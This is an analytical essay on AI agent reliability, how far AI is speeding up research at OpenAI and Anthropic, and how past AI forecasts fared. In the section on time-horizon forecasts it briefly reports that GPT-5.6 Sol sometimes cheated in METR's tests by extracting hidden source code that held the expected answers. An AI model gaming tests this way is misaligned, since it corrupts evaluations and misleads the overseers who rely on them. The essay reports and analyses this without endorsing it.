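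However, it may be too high as a guide to whole jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests and judged their tasks too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do a whole digital profession. Someone still has to work out what the client wants and turn it into a well-defined task.

### Where firms let agents work

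Firms use agents anyway, mostly under tight control. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that firms were already using or piloting.

Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had their agent follow a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. Some teams also limited what an agent could do. One agent that investigates software failures can read the company's systems and write a report, but an engineer has to make the repair.

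Frequent stops can use up most of the time an agent saves. Suppose a hundred-step task takes a person an hour, and someone spends five minutes checking the agent's work after every ten steps. The checks add up to 50 minutes, so the agent has to succeed more than 83% of the time to be worth using.

Unreliability limited how these firms used agents, but their teams reported gains. Some said that agents taking minutes to respond were still ten times faster than people. One agent prepares requests for insurance approval, a chore that takes clinicians away from patients.

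The sample favors successful systems, because Pan and colleagues looked for working systems and found many participants through their own networks. It also predates the best current models. If unreliability is what limits how many steps agents take on their own, a repeat of the survey in 2027 should show them taking many more.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Programmers adopted AI early and can test much of its output, so if AI produces large gains in any kind of work, it should do so in theirs. *AI's Reliability Gap* summarizes a study by Demirer, Yang and Musolff (2026) of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Coding agents increased the developers' coding activity by 180%, but releases of new software rose by only 30%. Use of apps from the major app stores didn't change noticeably.

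The ceiling on speed-up could produce the same numbers even if AI made no errors, though the essay treats the result as a problem for people who blame slow adoption for AI's modest effects. Suppose writing code was 36% of the work behind a release and agents made it 2.8 times as fast. A release would then take 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 77% of its old time, and developers could release 30% more. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%.

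The other 64% might consist of deciding what to build, talking to customers and waiting for approval, which more reliable agents would do little to shorten. Or it might include a lot of time spent reviewing code that nobody trusts, which more reliable agents would reduce. Activity is also a loose measure of progress, because an agent can produce much more code than a product needs.

Unreliability is an even weaker explanation for the flat app usage. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so usage could stay the same even if every new app were perfect.

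### Other reasons for small effects

Unreliability is one of at least five competing explanations for AI's modest effects on the economy. These explanations are hard to tell apart in national statistics, but they imply different outcomes at particular firms.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Unreliability | Output rises soon after a more reliable model takes over an unchanged workflow |
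| Slow reorganization | Gains keep growing for years with the same model, and new firms do much better than old ones |
| Regulation | AI takes over lightly regulated work much faster than similar regulated work |
| Liability | Firms use AI more once a vendor or insurer covers the losses, though it makes as many errors as before |
| Missing context | The same model succeeds when someone gives it the information it lacked |

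*Slow reorganization* has historical precedents. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to change their layout and routines. Automatic telephone switching was at first profitable only in larger markets, partly because the operators' work was tied to many other parts of the business. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, since measured productivity dips while firms pay for the changes and rises later. The small gains among programmers are only weak evidence against this explanation, because a programmer can adopt an agent in an afternoon while the company may still plan, approve and sell software as it did before.

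Pan and colleagues' survey offers some evidence on regulation. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. But these respondents had already put a system into use. The sample would not include projects that a regulator or legal department had stopped, so the survey probably understates how much regulation matters.

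*Liability* is partly a result of unreliability, because a firm that never makes errors has little to fear from lawsuits. But it can also have a separate effect. If a court would punish a hospital more severely for an AI's mistake than for a doctor's, the hospital may avoid an AI that errs less often than its doctors. A good test would be whether hospitals use the AI more once an insurer agrees to cover its mistakes, since its error rate would stay the same.

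The evidence for *missing context* is stronger. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, and found that in about three quarters of them the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen an unsound approach. They concluded that the agent lacked knowledge of the field more than the ability to carry out the work. For instance, it often wrote its own makeshift scripts instead of using the specialists' software.

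*AI's Reliability Gap* describes a more direct test, a benchmark of programming and database tasks in which researchers removed essential details or made the request ambiguous. The models could get the missing information by asking a simulated user. They solved roughly 75% to 89% of tasks at least once in three tries when given complete information, but only 4% to 24% when the request was incomplete or ambiguous. A later model, GPT-5.5, solved about 29% under the harder condition.

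This shows that context matters a great deal, but the models are also part of the problem. A competent employee who lacks a crucial detail asks for it. If firms have to anticipate everything an agent might need to know, they will spend much of the time they hoped to save. Better documents would help with the missing facts, but the agent's failure to notice that something is missing is a separate weakness, closely related to its failure to recognize its own mistakes.

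A task that Epoch dropped from its October trial is a small piece of evidence that unreliability can hold back automation. Claude Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The work changed once a better model was reliable enough, without years of reorganization. Unreliability was also the most common worry in an Anthropic survey of 81,000 AI users that the essay cites, although what people worry about may not be what limits output.

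The best evidence would come from firms that replace an old model with a new one and change nothing else. AI companies release new models every few months, so firms have many chances to do this. A firm would need to record how often each model fails, how long people spend checking its work, and how much finished work comes out. If the new model fails half as often but output hardly changes, the bottleneck is something other than the model's failures.

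### Jobs that forgive mistakes

The break-even rule for checking assumes that the person catches every failure. Before dropping the check, a firm has to know how much work it takes to fix an error that has reached a customer. Suppose the fix takes C hours, and doing the task by hand takes H hours and never goes wrong. Running the AI unattended takes less work on average if (1 − p)C is less than H, so the AI's success rate, p, has to exceed 1 − H/C.

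| Cost of an error on a one-hour task | Success rate needed to work unattended |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 90% |
| 100 hours | 99% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.9% |

People make mistakes too, which lowers the success rate the AI needs. If a person gets the task wrong 1% of the time, the AI needs to get it right only 98% of the time instead of 99%, or 98.9% instead of 99.9%.

Commercial design work falls at both ends of the table. Dunham (2026) interviewed Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who worked on the Remote Labor Index, for *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Evaluators sometimes preferred an AI's logo to a professional's. A client can reject a bad logo at a glance, ask for ten more and keep the best. But Sehwag pointed out that nobody will pay for a beautiful window design with the wrong dimensions. A mistake the client discovers only when the window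 arrives costs far more than the design did.

Tax advice can also fail by being correct but leaving out what the client most needs to know. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells training data, includes a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax, but it didn't mention that she would lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. An adviser who checked every sentence of the answer would find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, the adviser would have to think through the client's situation from the start, which would take nearly as long as doing the work.

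Most jobs contain both kinds of work. The adviser also sorts receipts, fills in forms and drafts routine letters, where mistakes are easy to find and fix. If the steps that require high reliability take a fifth of the adviser's time, agents could make the adviser up to five times as productive by doing the rest, even if they never become reliable enough for those steps.

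## Whether the same weaknesses slow the automation of AI research

Mistakes do less harm in AI research than in tax advice. A researcher can try ten changes to a training method and throw nine away, provided a test shows which one worked. Much of the work is also easy to check, for example by measuring whether a program runs faster. Unreliable agents should therefore become useful in AI laboratories earlier than in most offices.

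AI research also differs from other jobs because agents that speed it up may speed up the repair of their own weaknesses. The slow progress of past years would then be a poor guide for forecasting the next few.

### Agents at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that its agents already do three days' work for every day its human researchers do.

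An AI intern that can do a task may still fail at it most of the time. In November, a second installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. On nearly two thirds of these longer tasks, either a person stepped in or the agent failed.

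The share of the shorter tasks that agents completed unaided doubled in seven months, from 23% to 46%. An agent left alone with a three-hour task will still fail slightly more often than not. But by the break-even rule for checking, using the agent saves time if checking its work takes less than about 83 minutes.

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. The low success rate on serving code is some evidence against the idea that agents do well wherever a program can check the result, because a program can measure that code's speed and check its output.

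These rates may understate how fast the agents improved. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If researchers had delegated the same tasks as in March, the success rate would probably have risen more. The agents are also expensive. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top figure at $23,000.

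### Who leads the work at Anthropic

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led, rather than assisted with, 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. The figure for February was under 1%.

The estimate should be read with caution because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Judging who led a piece of work is easier than judging whether the work was good, but a model could still misread the records or give too much credit to the agent that typed the code. The rise since February is more believable than the exact level, provided the same rating method was used throughout.

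*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The extrapolation assumes that the work Claude doesn't yet lead is much like the work it does, but Anthropic probably gave Claude the easiest parts first.

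A 26% share would not by itself make research much faster. Even if the work Claude led took no time, research would be at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from AI's help with work that people still lead.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The effect does seem to be larger. A small METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks ending in late October 2026, putting in the hours of about two and a half full-time employees. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, headcount, computing power and the use of AI. METR published its report on November 5, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main figures.

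METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably contributed more in late 2025.

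The 1.9 figure depends on how the scores are analyzed, and other reasonable methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks, and scores on many of its benchmarks are close to the maximum.

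dprkay's Shortform (2026), a critical forum post, interprets the same data differently. It suggests that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when the company introduced the larger Mythos models, and rose moderately faster afterwards. The data fit this well if the later pace is 1.63 times the earlier one, so progress still sped up on this reading. The difference matters because a company can repeat the gain from a larger model only by building a still larger one.

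Anthropic's view was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the acceleration as significant but not yet twofold. Privately, it estimated a factor just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

### What Anthropic removed

METR also looked for anything that would stop the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This finding is the most relevant to the persistent weaknesses, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks before publication.

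METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organizations were quite unsure how to combine it.

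Readers must therefore trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most, and they have decent reasons to do so. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of the models, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. It also published a finding that Anthropic might not have welcomed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Even so, "no obvious bottleneck" is still only an informed opinion about a single year.

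The same assessment found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" there. Progress roughly doubled while people were still needed for that work.

### Evidence that doesn't use the index

An experiment would be more convincing than a trend line, but experiments on AI's benefits have become hard to run. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced programmers 20% slower. When it tried to repeat the experiment later that year, many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Those who declined were probably the ones who gained most from AI, so the results would have understated its benefits.

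METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes a model, or trains it further for a particular purpose. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

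The pilot measures how much more a newer model helps than an older one, so the full benefit of AI could be larger. But it used only one task, speeding up a script, which is nearly ideal for AI because anyone can see at once whether the script got faster. A person who had to decide which script was worth speeding up might have gained much less.

OpenAI's November post *Perplexity and Intelligence* also provides a record that doesn't depend on benchmarks. It gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models, a measure of how badly they predict the company's own unseen code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and compute, would have suggested that the decline would slow.

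The figure of seven isn't comparable to METR's 1.9 for Anthropic, because a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from agents rather than from people with good ideas. But it does make it less likely that the recent acceleration is an artifact of a few benchmarks. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring a great many further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

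A model that predicts code better can't necessarily detect its own mistakes. Lower loss should leave fewer gaps in its knowledge, but it won't by itself train the model to report uncertainty where gaps remain.

### Choosing what is worth doing

Agents are much weaker at research that takes judgment. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its researchers scored the proposals and found none useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

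Evaluations are hard to design because no program can check whether an evaluation is good. The designer has to guess which tasks will be hard for future models, what shortcuts the models will take and whether the results will be informative. The lack of an automatic check also makes it hard to use reinforcement learning to train models to design evaluations. Choosing a research direction is hard for the same reasons, and so is training models to do it.

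Earlier tests had found similar problems. When METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

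The next generation did not change that conclusion. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results in a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but it was uncertain. These observations date from September 23, before METR had finished its longer assessment. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary.

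These failures differ from an agent's tendency to do a task correctly one day and wrongly the next. A model may consistently pick a poor measure of success, and running it ten times won't help unless someone can recognize the best result. In AI research, the more familiar weaknesses mostly waste time and compute, because researchers can discard failed attempts. Poor judgment is a bigger reason the work still needs people.

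Hallucinations and unreliable work can still do harm when they look like findings. In GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch, missing answers became a key result. That sort of error could send a research team in the wrong direction for weeks. A laboratory that runs many more experiments also has many more results to check.

### Cotra's argument for a much larger speed-up

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that the doubling METR measured means AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because progress depends on more than their labor. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

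She argues that models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find *compute multipliers*, better methods that get more out of the same compute. If compute growth does not speed up, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and causes of the acceleration.

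Finding better methods takes labor as well as compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, using a standard economic formula in which the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. For discovery to go 2 to 3 times as fast with no extra compute, labor has to go 4 to 9 times as fast.

Lastly, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. This brings her estimate for today to about 10. She compares it to putting every Anthropic researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up from internal models at about 12.

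The estimate is very sensitive to the doubling it starts from. If better methods and more compute contributed equally to progress in the past, and AI has sped up only the methods, an overall speed-up of m requires labor to speed up by

L = (2m − 1)².

This leaves out Cotra's last step. METR's central figure of 1.9 gives a labor speed-up of about 8, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers gives about 3. Across METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9, the speed-up ranges from 1.4 to 23. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, the speed-up of 8 falls to about 6.

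The staff's estimate of 12 is weak support. People find it hard to say how long a task would have taken without AI, and AI may also change how many tasks they try. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR gave reasons to doubt even that. Kwa (2026) inferred a more than twofold speed-up from the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic's staff merged per day, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

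Other specialists had expected far less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold speed-up of labor. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that progress would be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. The models have improved a great deal since then, so these doubts do not refute Cotra, but a tenfold speed-up so soon would be very surprising.

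### How the speed-up could compound

Better models speed up AI researchers, who then build still better models sooner. Cotra writes that naively extrapolating this process implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

A toy example shows how a year can be enough. Suppose that AI research runs at twice its old pace, and that the pace doubles again each time the field makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The first doubling takes six months, the next takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and so on. The total never exceeds 12 months, however many doublings there are.

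Now suppose that ideas get harder to find, so that each step takes twice as much work as the one before. The doubling in speed only cancels the extra difficulty, and every step takes six months. Progress would still be remarkable, but it wouldn't accelerate. Research compounds only if the researchers' speed grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, and one year of doubled progress at one company is weak evidence either way.

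The hardest objection is that thinking faster doesn't make the chips faster. To a researcher in Cotra's bubble, a week-long training run would seem to take ten weeks. Her formula includes compute, but it also allows enough labor to make up for any shortage of it. By her formula, 10,000 times as much labor on the same chips would produce discoveries 100 times as fast. If some experiments have to run at full size before anyone knows whether an idea works, the true limit is much lower.

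Researchers can get around part of this by trying ideas on small models first, finding bugs before an expensive run starts, or dropping unpromising experiments early. Agents could help with all three, and already seem fairly good at watching training runs. But deciding what a small experiment implies for a large model takes the kind of judgment that models are still bad at.

### Slower research or a fixed limit

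The progress at OpenAI and Anthropic may mean that the weaknesses slow AI research without stopping it, since research has sped up even though agents still fail half of their three-hour tasks. Alternatively, the gains so far may have come from the work that was easiest to automate, in which case the work that people still have to do will soon limit further gains.

We can use Cotra's assumptions to estimate how tight such a cap would be. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. As before, better methods and more compute each supply half of normal progress.

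| Share of research work that people still do | Most that labor can speed up | Most that overall progress can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 2.1 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 2.7 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 5.5 times |

If labor at Anthropic has sped up tenfold, people there must spend at most a tenth as much time on each piece of research as before. Yet Anthropic estimates that people still lead about three quarters of the work. Both can be true only if leading now takes very little time, with a person picking the question, an agent doing nearly everything else, and the person glancing at the result. OpenAI's success rates make that hard to believe of research in general, although Anthropic's internal models may be better.

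The table also suggests why both readings could be right for a while. Cutting the human share from 25% to 10% raises the limit on overall progress from 1.5 to 2.1 times its old pace, which would feel like a large speedup to people in the lab. But if the last 10% consists of choosing directions and judging results, and agents stay poor at both, progress would level off at about twice its old pace, even though a forecaster who saw the speedup might expect the next improvement in agents to bring another.

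The evidence so far leans toward the first reading for 2027. METR saw the hidden data and found no obvious bottleneck, the tests of judgment were run on models that Anthropic was already using when it sped up, and the share of work that Claude leads is rising quickly. If there were a cap, researchers would spend more of their day reviewing agents' work, results would go unread for longer, and further improvements in coding would stop affecting how quickly new models arrive. OpenAI already tracks how its researchers spend their time, so it could notice the first of these signs early.

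### Whether faster research will repair the weaknesses

If AI research runs twice as fast, a weakness that would have taken four more years to fix might take two. This holds only if the extra research goes into that weakness and agents can do the kind of research involved.

Agents are well suited to some research on reliability. An agent can test whether a change in training makes a model more consistent by running the model five times on each of a thousand tasks, scoring the answers automatically, and counting how often all five runs succeed. It can test calibration in the same way. Agents could test thousands of small variations like this without anyone reading the answers. If developers have hardly begun to train for consistency, as the Princeton team suspects, automated research could bring quick gains here.

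It is less clear that companies will use automated AI research to fix these weaknesses. More capable models sell, and the measures that show research accelerating are mostly of average ability. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

Agents would also help least in fixing the weaknesses that are hardest to measure. Training a model to notice what a tax client most needs to know, or to keep a confidence, requires a way to test whether it has done so. Kalai and colleagues also want better tests for hallucination, since the usual ones reward guessing. METR's researchers found no model's work on designing such tests useful.

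Good tasks become scarce again when researchers need to measure very high reliability. Supporting a claim of 99% success requires 300 flawless results, and by the same arithmetic a claim of 99.9% requires about 3,000. Agents can attempt 3,000 tasks overnight if there are enough chips, but someone has to make sure that the tasks are realistic, different from one another and free of mistakes. For now people do that work, and a faster model doesn't speed them up much.

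## How earlier forecasts about these weaknesses turned out

Company heads, researchers and professional forecasters have spent years predicting when AI would reach various milestones, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Most predictions of when a weakness would end were too early. Forecasts of how long a task AI could finish were sometimes too high in 2025 and nearly always too low in 2026.

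### Hallucination by 2025

In June 2023 a professor in New Delhi told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that hallucination becomes a serious problem when ChatGPT writes recipes. Altman replied that OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years," which meant between December 2024 and June 2025 (Fortune, 2023). On July 1, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes shocking claims, asks users not to trust* (2025) quoted Altman as saying that ChatGPT "should be the tech that you don't trust that much."

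Altman never said how much better he meant, so nobody can score the forecast exactly. Web search had made answers to short factual questions much more accurate by that August. But without search, most models still gave more wrong answers than right ones in November 2025, and Gemini 4's very low error rates came only in 2026. He was probably right about the direction of change but about a year too early.

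In April 2024, Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) reported that prediction from a former Google AI researcher, but hallucinations had not been solved by April 2025.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had said the opposite in 2023: "This isn't fixable." She gave no date, so only a fix could prove her wrong, and so far nobody has found one. In late 2025, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, put the chance of a "yes" at 8% on the question *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* They were right to doubt it, but that took little foresight so close to the deadline.

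### Agents in the workforce in 2025

In January 2025 Altman predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies." Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year later, Newport judged in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that this had not happened.

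In *Agents of action*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a similar forecast for 2025. He expected AI to be "way smarter and more accurate" and to start acting on people's behalf. That December, Bloomberg (2025) asked him about Copilot Actions, Microsoft's agent for such tasks. He said that it was still experimental and that it "doesn't always get it right."

Altman's forecast is hard to refute because he said "may", and some firms were using agents in 2025. But most of the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey took at most ten steps before a person intervened, which falls far short of changing what companies produce.

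The forecast was only slightly off for programmers. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that in December 2025 tens of thousands of them found they could leave Claude Opus 4.5 to work alone on a sizable project. Agents have taken longer to handle errands. In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra could not find a documented case of an agent organizing even a child's birthday party from start to finish.

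Altman did better when he predicted a new ability. In June 2025 he bet that agents would help discover new knowledge in 2026, "at least in some small ways" (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026 agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics.

### Time horizons in 2026

The most precise forecasts were about METR's time horizons. In late 2025, when the longest published 50% horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, about a dozen METR staff predicted in an informal poll how long it would be by the end of 2026. At least one outside commenter thought their answers were far above the trend. Traders on Manifold bet on similar questions in *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) and *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*.

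| Forecaster | Made | Forecast of the longest 50% horizon | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff | Late 2025 | 68% chance of more than 16 hours, 29% of more than 32 | End of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
| Manifold | December 2025 | Median of about 9 hours, 15% chance of 16 or more | Models released by August 2026 | At least 16 hours in May |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Median of 24 hours, 20% chance of more than 40 | End of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
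| Manifold | February 2026 | Median of about 20 hours, 23% chance of more than 32 | End of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |

All four groups guessed too low by a factor of roughly two. At the current pace, that amounts to about four months of progress, and METR's own estimates could be off by as much. The result doesn't show that METR's staff forecast badly, because events with a 29% chance happen fairly often.

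Cotra may have overcorrected when she revised her forecast a few weeks later. She guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December if anyone could measure it, but METR's figure for November is closer to her original forecast of 24 hours than to 100.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the 80% horizon instead. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it surveyed AI experts, *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records at predicting events) and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected the longest 80% horizon to be 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, compared with 3.4 hours for the median expert and 3 hours for the median member of the public.

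On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's estimate but 24 minutes below the superforecasters'. Later models have probably passed the superforecasters' estimate too. A 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 4 to 10 hours, if the ratio between the two is within the range METR has found for earlier models.

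The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so the superforecasters expected it to double about every seven months. That was the pace METR had first measured in 2025, but horizons had recently been growing nearly twice as fast.

Even these forecasts can be hard to settle. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, so the outcome of a bet on 16 hours would have depended on that choice.

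### Two researchers who changed their minds

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin uses this reversal to show how quickly opinion changed. Karpathy's forecast was clearly wrong about agents that programmers would find useful, but it could still prove right about agents that can take over a whole job, since the decade runs until 2035.

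Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. He had thought it plausible that 50% horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was only 2 hours and 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He also expected horizons to double about every 170 days, which would have taken them from GPT-5's level to only about 15 hours by November 2026.

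Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raised the probability to just under 30%, this time by the end of 2028. Greenblatt explained that he had underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy to check. He had expected the 50% horizon on those tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, and now thought it was about 20 times as long. On such tasks, an agent can write its own tests and use them to keep improving its program, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result.

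Greenblatt still found that agents made poor judgments and failed to recognize their own mistakes, and he thought their judgment was improving much more slowly than their other abilities. His forecast was too low because agents could do months of work despite these weaknesses.

### AI 2027, behind and then perhaps ahead

In the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, AI systems that outperform the best human programmers are in wide use at a leading laboratory by March 2027. Actual progress soon fell behind the scenario. The forum user tdko noted in August 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, was 75%, while the scenario had 85% by the end of that month. One of the scenario's published curves also put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but the best model was still at about three hours in May 2026. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario,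 agreed that progress was slower than the scenario, but pointed out that the curve was a simplified version of the group's model.

A year later, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The group's biggest error was overestimating public attention to AI. AI research had also sped up much less than the scenario predicted, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

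In November, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, Mowshowitz judged that research acceleration was several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. It had been well behind in August and is unlikely to have moved that far in three months. More likely, the August and November judgments rest on different estimates of the speed-up. METR's figure is also considerably lower when it includes other developers' models, so it is too early to say that actual progress is ahead of the scenario.

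Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, pushed their forecasts back during 2025 and then brought them forward again. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for superhuman programming slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In April 2026, both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, after time horizons grew faster than expected and new coding agents impressed them. Karpathy and Greenblatt changed their minds over the same few months, so the four revisions reflect one shared surprise more than separate discoveries.

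### Trends, obstacles and disappearing weaknesses

People who extended measured trends made better forecasts than people who predicted that a particular obstacle would slow progress, at least on METR's measure. Most of the trend-based forecasts for 2026 were off by a few months of progress. A commenter in tdko's thread predicted that models would fall below even the slower, older trend before they reached 8- to 16-hour tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, well above that trend. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that limits on reinforcement learning would slow growth by the end of 2027, which hasn't happened yet.

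People who named obstacles were often right that they existed. Many commentators in late 2025 thought that AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable or could keep learning from experience. Wiblin sees no progress on continual learning since then, yet agents became useful. He thinks that more data and computing power made mistakes at each step so rare that delegating a well-specified task became quicker than doing it oneself. The commentators mainly misjudged how much AI could do with the obstacle still in place, but their claim about whole jobs has not been disproved.

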